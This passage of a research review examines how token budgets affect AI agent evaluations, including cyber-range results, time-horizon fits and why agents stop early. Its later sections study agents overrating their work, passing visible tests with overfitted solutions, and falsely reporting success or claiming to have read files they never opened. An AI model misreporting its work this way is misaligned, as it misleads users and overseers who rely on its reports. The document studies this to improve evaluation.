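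The 59% is probably a relative increase too. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and adding 59% to that gives 15.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* later reported an average of 16 steps for the same model with up to 100 million tokens. The tenfold increase in budget therefore added about six steps. The evidence that scores keep rising without a plateau is weaker above 10 million tokens, because AISI had 15 runs of some models up to 10 million tokens and only 5 runs up to 100 million.

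Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was the first to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI found that its score was still rising at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version of the same model, whose score levelled off at a high average before the token cap. AISI reports that none of the models it tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have hidden every complete success. There was little sign of gains from larger budgets on a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newest models in the seven-model study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps.

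### Why average scores rise smoothly

Although the average score rises smoothly with the token budget, extra tokens help with any one task mainly within a fairly narrow range of budgets. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each task in two agent evaluations and found that successful runs of the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on each task therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero, climbs through that range and then levels off.

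Plotted against the logarithm of the token budget, the average score looks like a straight line when tasks become solvable at widely spread budgets. In an invented example, eight tasks become solvable at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds one task, or 12.5 percentage points, so the average rises steadily even though the score on each task jumps suddenly. Above 128 million tokens the line is flat because there are no tasks left to solve.

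In the example, going from 32 to 64 million tokens does not help with seven of the eight tasks. A benchmark without tasks that need the larger budgets will look saturated regardless of what the model could do with more tokens. SWE-Bench Pro may be such a case, because very large budgets do help with very long software tasks. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

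Runs with small token budgets may also provide some information about performance at larger ones. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues studied needs five runs of each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens in total. They report that statistical fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Such fits are poor at predicting which additional tasks a new model will be able to solve, so they can only supplement large-budget runs.

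Tasks with no maximum score make it easier to see whether returns diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, which convert pairwise wins into points, as in chess, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The paper compares the systems with a reference agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Given ten times as many attempts as a copy of itself, the reference agent is ten times as likely to produce the better result, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds exactly 400 points. The real agents kept improving throughout the range, but at large budgets their ratings rose no faster than the reference agent's, which means their returns there were at most log-linear.

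### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Tests with a small token budget detect gains in efficiency more readily than gains in the range of tasks a model can eventually solve, because a model that needs fewer tokens completes more tasks within the cap. These tests miss new abilities that only appear after tens of millions of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues separated gains in reach, reliability and efficiency by comparing older and newer models task by task. For efficiency, they counted only the output tokens of successful runs. For each benchmark, they fitted a regression on model release date and task difficulty. The table shows the difference these regressions estimate between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

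| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +60 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both gains were larger on harder tasks. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the average could understate any saving. McFadyen and colleagues so repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had reached. The capture-the-flag saving, now measured on 27 of the 71 tasks, shrank from 75% to 60%, and the other three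 benchmarks still showed savings.

AISI notes that, despite these averages, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

It's less clear whether newer models gain more from each additional token. AISI says that they turn extra compute into larger gains, but in its paper's data this varies by benchmark. The slope of the curve after a model's first successes rises with release date almost without exception on the capture-the-flag tasks, and less regularly on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The relationship is weak on SWE-Bench Pro and practically absent on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis of models by release period, found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It did find that the largest useful budget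 had grown over time, though performance still levelled off at some point in every period. Both analyses support giving newer models larger budgets.

### Where extra tokens help most

The coding example from the first section shows why AISI expects extra compute to help most when agents can check their own work. A failed test shows the agent that its first repair was wrong, and often where, so the agent can use that information in its next attempt. An agent that gives medical advice has no comparable test, so it can write ten more answers without finding out which is best.

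*Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same token budgets on 15 hard coding tasks but varied how the model could use them. With 1,000 tokens, generating several independent solutions and keeping the best solved 80% of tasks, while revising code after feedback solved only 58%. With 5,000 tokens, revising after feedback solved 93%, while independent solutions solved 78%, a change from 80% that is within the noise. With 20,000 tokens, every strategy that used feedback solved at least 97.8%. Reasoning without feedback rose from 60% at 1,000 tokens to 73% at 5,000, then levelled off well below 100%. The tasks and budgets are tiny by the standards of agent evaluations, but the model and tasks stayed the same, so the differences between strategies must come from how the model used its tokens, an effect that is harder to isolate by comparing benchmarks.

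HealthBench fits this explanation, since its agents had no tools and their scores didn't rise. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because its agents also had no tools but gained 8.3 points without any feedback. Part of the reason may be the scoring rule, which counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is right. On short questions, a larger budget allows more guesses, and some will be correct even if the agent can't tell which. When the harness gave agents feedback on whether they were right, the gain rose to 15.5 points.

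An agent that can run code won't necessarily gain from a larger budget either. AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest large budgets may not keep raising scores on all software engineering tasks. Running code to check its work helps an agent only as long as it can think of something new to try when the check fails.

### When a flat curve reflects the model's limit

A score curve can flatten because runs end before they use up their token budget, as on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found that when agents received feedback, only about 1% of the failed runs on this benchmark used all 30 million tokens. The rest ended under the rule against repeated answers, so a cap of 60 million tokens would have changed almost nothing. On TerminalBench, 39% of failed runs used up the budget, and the curve was still rising.

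The rule against repetition ends runs here, as native stopping did in the ten-run example. Agents that keep submitting an answer after learning that it is wrong do seem to have run out of ideas, which is evidence of a limit in the model. But the harness ended those runs, so nobody knows how many would have recovered. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the language model used to check whether two answers are the same may be stricter on some benchmarks than others.

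Running several models in the same harness can help explain why scores plateau. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Since all the models had the same harness and problems, neither can be an absolute barrier, and the early plateau probably reflects what the older models could do in that harness. On HealthBench, all six models, old and new, levelled off within 16,000 tokens, which suggests a shared cause. The paper mentions limits in medical knowledge, an unsuitable harness and a language-model judge that no longer distinguishes good answers from better ones. The judge was noisy. On answers where two stronger judges agreed, the differences between its scores and theirs had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

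Two models can also have the same flat curve for different reasons. In the joint government exercise *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, two openly released models gained almost nothing on Cybench beyond 1 million tokens. One of them, Model E, hit the cap of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, yet doubling the cap barely helped. Judging from the logs, this is probably because it used the extra tokens mostly to repeat itself. In 55% of the runs that the evaluators examined, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

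The second, Model F, hit the cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs and usually stopped long before it, so a larger cap couldn't have shown what it would have done had it continued. Its flat curve is therefore weaker evidence of a capability limit than Model E's, although the two curves look alike.

*Thinking Before Thinking* proposes two measurements that help with such cases: the share of the budget that the agent used, and whether a correct answer appeared anywhere in the run, even if the agent submitted something else. For example, an agent may have a correct proof in its memory but submit a flawed revision. Its score would stay flat with a larger budget even though it had found a correct proof, because it failed to recognise that the proof was correct.

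The most convincing evidence that the model, rather than the harness, causes a plateau would come from runs that continued to a much higher token cap without improving, under several harnesses with different stopping rules and ways of managing context. McFadyen and colleagues used only one harness, so their flat curves don't meet that standard.

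## Whether token caps distort time horizons and the rate of progress

Evaluators often track AI progress by how quickly models' time horizons double. A token cap that lowers every model's horizon by the same factor does not change this doubling time, but one that lowers newer models' horizons by a larger factor makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that caps affected newer models more on cybersecurity tasks, while METR found that a larger budget barely changed one model's horizon on software tasks.

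### How evaluators fit a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. The formula for reading off a horizon in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies this curve:

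P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of around 30 minutes.

The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Success varies widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest sometimes.

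If long tasks need more tokens, a cap adds failures mainly on the longest tasks. Suppose an uncapped model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. A cap that stops every task longer than 2.5 hours must lower the 50% horizon a lot, but it doesn't affect most of the tasks that determine the 80% horizon. All else equal, the 80% horizon should be less sensitive to token caps than the 50% horizon.

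### How tokens grow with human time

AISI compared tokens with human time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model in its data, so that wasteful runs would not inflate the result. The tokens needed grew as a power of human time:

N = c · tᵃ

Suppose a task that takes a human t hours needs N = c·t^a tokens, where c is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs and a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the task's length then doubles the tokens needed if a is 1.0, and multiplies them by about 1.6 if a is 0.7. A cap of B tokens is therefore enough for tasks of up to (B/c)^(1/a) hours.

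For illustration, suppose a one-hour task costs 1 million tokens.

| Exponent (a) | Longest task within 2.5 million tokens | Longest task within 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 hours | 267 hours |
| 1.0 | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 1.18 | 2.2 hours | 28 hours |

The last row uses a steeper exponent from *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how hard a question models can answer without writing out their reasoning. It found that a tenfold increase in time horizon, measured in human time, was associated with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. The study measured single answers rather than agent runs, so the exponent may not apply to agents.

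AISI's exponent may be too low. A task that needs more tokens than the evaluator allowed has no successful run, so it drops out of the fit, and such tasks are probably long ones that need many tokens. AISI's own rule of thumb also implies that token use grows faster with task length than the exponent does. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and week-long work at billions. But with an exponent of 1.0, if a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would use only 300,000. The rule may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens, or it may be rough. AISI says that the full analysis is forthcoming and that tasks vary widely around the trend, which it has tested only on cyber and software tasks.

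### AISI's estimates at two caps

AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its capture-the-flag suite with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier, and from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model.

If tokens were the only obstacle, models with 20 times the budget could complete tasks 20 times as long if token use grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), and 72 times as long if the exponent were 0.7. The frontier time horizon rose only sevenfold, so even the best models must fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

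The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI had human timings for just over a third of the suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The evidence for the direction of the change is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

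The cap also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An invented older model shows how this can happen:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Frontier model, a year later | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Growth over the year | 8 times | 28 times |
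| Doubling time | 4 months | 2.5 months |

The larger budget multiplies the older model's time horizon by two and the newer model's by seven. With that budget, the horizon doubles 4.8 times in the year instead of 3, which makes the trend 60% steeper. If the larger budget had multiplied both models' horizons by seven, the doubling time would be 4 months at either budget.

Dividing AISI's best-known estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, by 1.6 to get 2.9 months would be a mistake, because the 60% and the 4.7-month estimate cover different periods and models. The 60% compares two token budgets for models from the past year only. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 for progress since late 2024, before the results for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which were well above the trend.

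Other choices also change the estimated doubling time, though by less. Leaving out a single model moves AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, depending on the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new task suite and new evaluation software shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which makes the trend about 23% steeper.

### Why AISI keeps a cap that it considers too low

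AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, though it acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. One reason is that giving every model the same allowance keeps results comparable. The other is that, without a cap, AISI found success rates on the suite so high that a time horizon couldn't be calculated. Fitting the logistic curve requires failures to show where success falls off, and the cap causes some.

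Even with the cap, few failures remain on the longest tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. These results also limit how far the power law can explain the effect of the cap. The newest models can complete some tasks that take an expert a full working day in fewer than 2.5 million tokens, so the number of tokens needed depends on the model as well as the task. AISI expects that the minimum number needed may change as models improve. A rise in the time horizon measured under the cap can therefore reflect greater token efficiency as well as the ability to solve harder tasks.

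AISI states the token budget when it interprets a time horizon. For instance, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task.

A second cyber study supports the same conclusion, but its design has a flaw. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on work by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that used METR's method with a budget of 2 million tokens. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, puts GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon at 3.1 hours with that budget and at 10.5 hours after Lyptus re-ran the failures with 10 million tokens. Re-running only the failures can raise the success rate by chance but can't lower it. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task at either budget would appear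 to improve to 75%. The extra tokens probably account for some of the increase, but 10.5 hours is likely too high.

### METR's test

METR once capped its runs at 2 million tokens because agents seemed to stop improving before they reached that limit. By early 2026 it had raised its budgets to 8 million tokens per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last budget was larger partly because a technical difference made each of that model's actions use more tokens, so the budgets don't accurately measure how much work each model could do.

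After the runs finish, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough by recalculating the time horizon at each smaller budget, counting every run that had not finished by then as a failure. If the horizon stops rising well before the cap, more tokens would probably add little. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the benefit of going beyond 5 million tokens was modest.

A sudden rise in performance just before the token cap is harder to interpret. In some of METR's runs, it happened because agents were reminded to submit when they had few tokens left. Those agents already had usable work but hadn't submitted it, so the late rise doesn't show that they needed the whole budget.

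In February 2026, while comparing its own harnesses with commercial ones, METR noticed that the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so it repeated the measurement with a budget of 32 million. The time horizon "barely changed", and METR concluded that the token budget probably wasn't a huge factor. It called the second measurement preliminary and gave no figure for it.

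METR currently chooses a harness using a small development set, runs the test tasks up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the budget was sufficient. It doesn't apply a single cap to all models, which avoids holding back newer ones, but it relies on the check to detect when the budget was too small.

As in the ten-run example, early stopping can flatten this curve too, and a higher cap would not reveal the missing gains.

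### Why the two results might differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the different starting budgets. AISI raised its budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, while METR started at 8 million, by which point most of the easy gains may already have occurred. A cap matters little if it cuts off only tasks that the model would fail anyway. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's suite was about 5 hours. If the model needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, 8 million tokens are enough for an 8-hour task, which is longer than most tasks the model can solve.

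AISI's sevenfold rise in the time horizon took 4.3 doublings of the token budget. If every doubling multiplied the horizon by the same factor, the two doublings in METR's test would have raised it from 5 hours to 13, or by a factor of about 2.5, but METR described barely any change. The starting point would have to matter a great deal to account for the whole difference.

AISI favors the explanation that newer models make better use of large budgets, and its frontier estimates include models released after Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens by the paper's measure of remaining growth. So the same model kept improving on cyber tasks at a larger budget than the one at which METR saw almost no gain on software tasks. Model generation may affect the size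 of the gain, but it can't fully explain why METR found so little.

More tokens don't always improve performance on cyber tasks either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Model E's performance on Cybench stayed flat with more tokens. A model seems to need some ability to make progress on a task before more tokens help.

Early stopping is a plausible cause that nobody has ruled out. METR describes one run in which Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A higher token cap would not have helped that run. METR thinks prompts urging agents not to give up early could improve performance moderately. In AISI's cyber tests, the agents learned whether they had succeeded, so they had less reason to treat a failed attempt as finished.

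The same feature makes feedback another possible explanation. AISI collected its cyber data only with feedback on success, so the data can't show how much the horizon would rise without it. The software benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment are some evidence against feedback as a general explanation. Raising the token budget from the usual level to the cap added 0.27 points on SWE-Bench Pro both with and without feedback. On TerminalBench, it added 1.2 points with feedback and 1.3 without. But both comparisons start from already large budgets, and neither measures a time horizon.

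AISI's time horizons responded far more to the token budget than METR's did, and task length explains less of this difference than it might seem to. AISI's cyber suite has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, while METR's current suite has 31 out of 228. Length could still matter for tasks much longer than any in either suite.

### Software tasks that take weeks

*MirrorCode*, the benchmark by Epoch AI and METR that AISI cites, tests that range. The agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and biology tools. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, 4,000 times AISI's cyber token cap. The paper's experiments had a limit of 1 billion tokens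 for all but the largest programs and had no time limit, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of its final cost. Another attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

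Some software tasks thus require large budgets, so METR's result can't mean that software agents have no use for them. But large budgets are not sufficient. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs. The gap between model generations also remains large under generous budgets. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

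METR considers its time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite, and MirrorCode can't supply the missing long tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of that suite, METR explained that MirrorCode was less representative of its existing tasks and that models had partly saturated it during development. The programs that models must rebuild are also public, so models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs that had passed a screen for memorisation and failed on some that showed signs of it. This suggests that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, but doesn't rule out that it contributes.

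### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Evaluators could run Opus 4.5 and a newer model on both METR's software tasks and AISI's cyber tasks, using one harness and a cap of 50 million tokens. They would test each model on each task set with native stopping and with forced continuation, and run both versions with and without feedback on correctness, for a total of 16 conditions. If the agents don't know their budget, one set of runs per condition is enough to estimate the time horizon at every smaller cap.

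The explanations predict different results:

- If early stopping hid the gain in METR's test, Opus 4.5's software horizon should rise with the budget only under forced continuation.
- If feedback drives the gains, the cyber horizons should flatten without it.
- If model generation is decisive, the newer model should gain on both suites under every rule.
- If the starting budget explains the difference, both suites should show most of their gains below 8 million tokens.
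- If the cause is something about the tasks themselves, the software horizon should stay flat in every condition while the cyber horizon rises.

A version that needs less compute would continue each failed run in METR's 32-million-token test from where the agent stopped, up to the original cap. Unlike retrying the failed tasks from the beginning, this would not give the agent another chance at a lucky start. If few of the continued runs succeeded, early stopping could not explain much of METR's result.

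## Why agents stop early, and how often they are wrong about being finished

Continuing METR's failed runs would show how many could have succeeded if the agents had not stopped early, but not why the agents stopped. The reason matters because an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished may need to see only one failed test to resume work, while an agent that has run out of ideas may gain nothing from more time. Logs and final messages give some evidence of why an agent stopped.

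### Reasons for stopping with budget left

Some agents stop because they wrongly believe that their work is correct. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent didn't find the cause until the user objected. Its routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. In an automated evaluation, nobody would have restarted the server, and the run would have ended with the false claim.

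Some agents stop early because they judge the task impossible. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), some failed runs on simulated customer-service requests ended with messages such as "I'm unable to apply that override". The grader required a different outcome in these runs, so the agent had probably missed something it could have done. Agents have also given up this way on ExploitBench and PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers.

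Stopping early can be reasonable too. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent designs an aircraft and gets twelve practice flights to test it. In the 144 Claude Opus 5.5 runs that Cole and colleagues read, the agent used all twelve flights every time and usually submitted within 15 to 20 minutes of the last one, often with hours to spare. In one run it explained, "I have about three hours left but no flight tests remaining". Without more flights, it had no good way to tell whether another change would help.

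An agent may also stop to wait for a user who isn't there. METR found that GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding harness Codex, ended many runs with a short report and an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR's researcher took this as a sign that the model didn't realise it was in a fully automated evaluation. If a harness ends the run at the first reply without a tool call, an offer like this ends the run just as giving up would.

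Agents may also stop early because they are poorly aware of time or budget. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 research post, describes experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the task was.

These reasons can be hard to tell apart. On an OWE-Bench task about compressing a record of database changes, Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early because it believed that little was left to gain. This looks like a sensible judgment that more work wasn't worthwhile, but the agent had little evidence for it because it hadn't tested its program on larger, unfamiliar workloads. In the METR run described earlier, Opus 4.5 submitted a solution that it had recognised as weak, which doesn't fit any of these reasons well.

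### How well agents judge their own work

OWE-Bench gives the most detailed evidence on agents wrongly believing they have finished. Agents can test their solutions on visible cases, but hidden cases determine the score. They can submit as many versions as they like, and the last one counts. Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each of the 26 tasks, for 2,912 trials.

Agents ended 91% of trials by making a final submission, and in 59% they still had more than a tenth of their time left. Only 7% of trials reached the time limit without a submission. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time, Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used 8%.

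After each trial, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the log of the run, and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All 14 models overestimated, by 21 points on average. The average error ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model also gave a range that it considered 80% likely to contain the true score. The true score fell within that range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. In the prompt, Cole and colleagues had pointed out the difference between visible and hidden cases and asked for the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious.

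A forecast made after the run may differ from what the agent believed when it stopped. But the logs contain the agent's estimate of its score in 89% of runs, and those estimates were too high by 25 points. The tasks are also unusually hard, because Cole and colleagues rejected any that frontier agents already did well on. Agents may judge easier work more accurately.

Not every agent overrates its work. In the experiments on time awareness, agents rebuilt existing programs and then scored their own work out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7 points, but Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15. Both models overrated their failed attempts to rebuild the programming language PHP. They recognised that the work had gone wrong but still gave themselves about 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

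Agents are better at comparing versions of their work than at judging whether it is finished. In OWE-Bench, the version an agent chose as its final submission scored on average less than 2 points below the best one it had submitted during the run. So an agent can be right that its latest change improved the work and still be badly wrong about whether the work is ready.

### Why more checking did not help

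The agents in OWE-Bench already checked their work a lot, but they built their checks from the cases they had been given, so a solution that fitted those cases too closely would pass. Final versions scored 18 points higher on those cases than on the hidden ones, while the agents expected a gap of only 5.5 points.

On one task, agents had to detect faults in machine bearings from vibration data and then do the same for machines they hadn't seen. Every final version got a perfect score on the visible data, but the average hidden score was 33%. On another, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured the speedup only on those programs. Across the software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts (about one in seven) passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Rerunning the visible checks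 would not have exposed these failures.

In half of all runs, the agent noted that its work might not hold up on new cases, but its forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the others.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to validate its changes would help. They took 192 finished solutions that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had produced for two tasks: designing concrete buildings, and arranging the functions in a program so that it loads fewer pages of memory. They then gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each solution. They did this twice for every solution, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare each change with the current version on the visible cases and keep the original if nothing proved better.

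The validation instruction made the agents more cautious: they resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. But the average scores differed by only 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 1.7. Across both instructions, 92 runs ended with a worse solution than they started with. In 80 of them, the score on the visible cases had stayed the same or risen, so it did not reveal the loss.

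### Whether agents know how much budget or time they need

To decide when to stop, an agent also needs some idea of how many tokens the rest of the task will take. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded complete runs without a budget limit, then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how many more tokens it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. In their example, an agent must find which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. After one search it has used 420 tokens of a 1,400-token budget and estimates that it needs another 450 to 700. It actually needs 570, which is within that range.

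Lin and colleagues tested how well five models could estimate the resources they still needed to finish a task. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repairs from SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, in the warehouse, where its estimated ranges contained the true value 50% of the time. On SWE-bench, the models' ranges contained the true value between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task set, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them.

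This optimism led the models to keep working too long rather than stop too early. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, ending each run at the first "impossible" verdict saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

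The models gave a false "impossible" verdict at 2.2% to 6.6% of the turns tested in successful runs. This may be a bigger problem in long runs, because every turn is another chance of a false verdict. If the errors were independent, a 2.2% rate per turn would end 23% of successful twelve-turn runs and nearly 90% of successful hundred-turn runs. The actual losses were much smaller, partly because many of the runs were short. The model settings listed in *BAGEN* show that the models made their estimates with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

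Agents also estimate time poorly, but they err in the other direction. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* includes experiments on tasks from ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The table shows the average times for two agents, which made their predictions before starting.

| Agent | Predicted time | Actual time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
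| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 60.5% |

Both agents tended to guess about an hour and a half, and Claude's estimate looks accurate mainly because its runs happened to take about that long. On a wider set of 235 tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of about three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about seven, with the largest errors on short tasks.

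Agents can underestimate the tokens a task needs and still overestimate the time it takes. Lin and colleagues asked agents during a run, mostly on small tasks, how many more tokens they would need, while in the other experiments agents estimated the total time before starting. Agents may also base their time estimates on how long people take.

How well an agent can judge elapsed time depends on the information the harness gives it. Asked about a finished run, agents with access to a clock almost always got the elapsed time right. Agents that saw only a reconstructed transcript did much worse, and their errors doubled when the researchers removed the timestamps. The harness may also affect when an agent stops, since GPT-5.6 Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

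An agent that doesn't track its budget can produce the flat curve described in the first section. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compares two agents that use Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer research questions and may stop before using all their tool calls. The standard agent hardly ever opened a web page, and its accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every budget of 30 calls or more. The accuracy of the agent that tracked its budget rose from 29.8% with 3 calls to 37.4% with 200. That agent also had a component that verified its answers, so tracking the budget may not explain the whole gain.

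### How often agents falsely claim to have finished

Several 2026 studies count false claims in agent runs, but they define a false claim differently. Advani looked for runs in which the agent said it had succeeded but the state of the environment showed that it had failed. The runs were public ones from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service simulations, and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps for email, payments and music. *CodeActionBench* (2026) applies a similar definition to agents that control a robot by writing code.

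Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked what agents said they had done rather than whether they had succeeded. They asked twelve models to review collections of files that fit in the models' context windows, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Yang and colleagues applied a still broader definition to reports from real programming sessions, counting any claim about the agent's work that the records contradicted or didn't support.

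| Study | What counts as a false claim | Measured among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | The agent says it has completed the request, but the database shows otherwise | Failed runs | 45–48% |
| Advani, telecom | As above | Failed runs | 3% |
| Advani, AppWorld | The agent records a success, but the tests fail | Failed runs with a recorded verdict | 75.8% |
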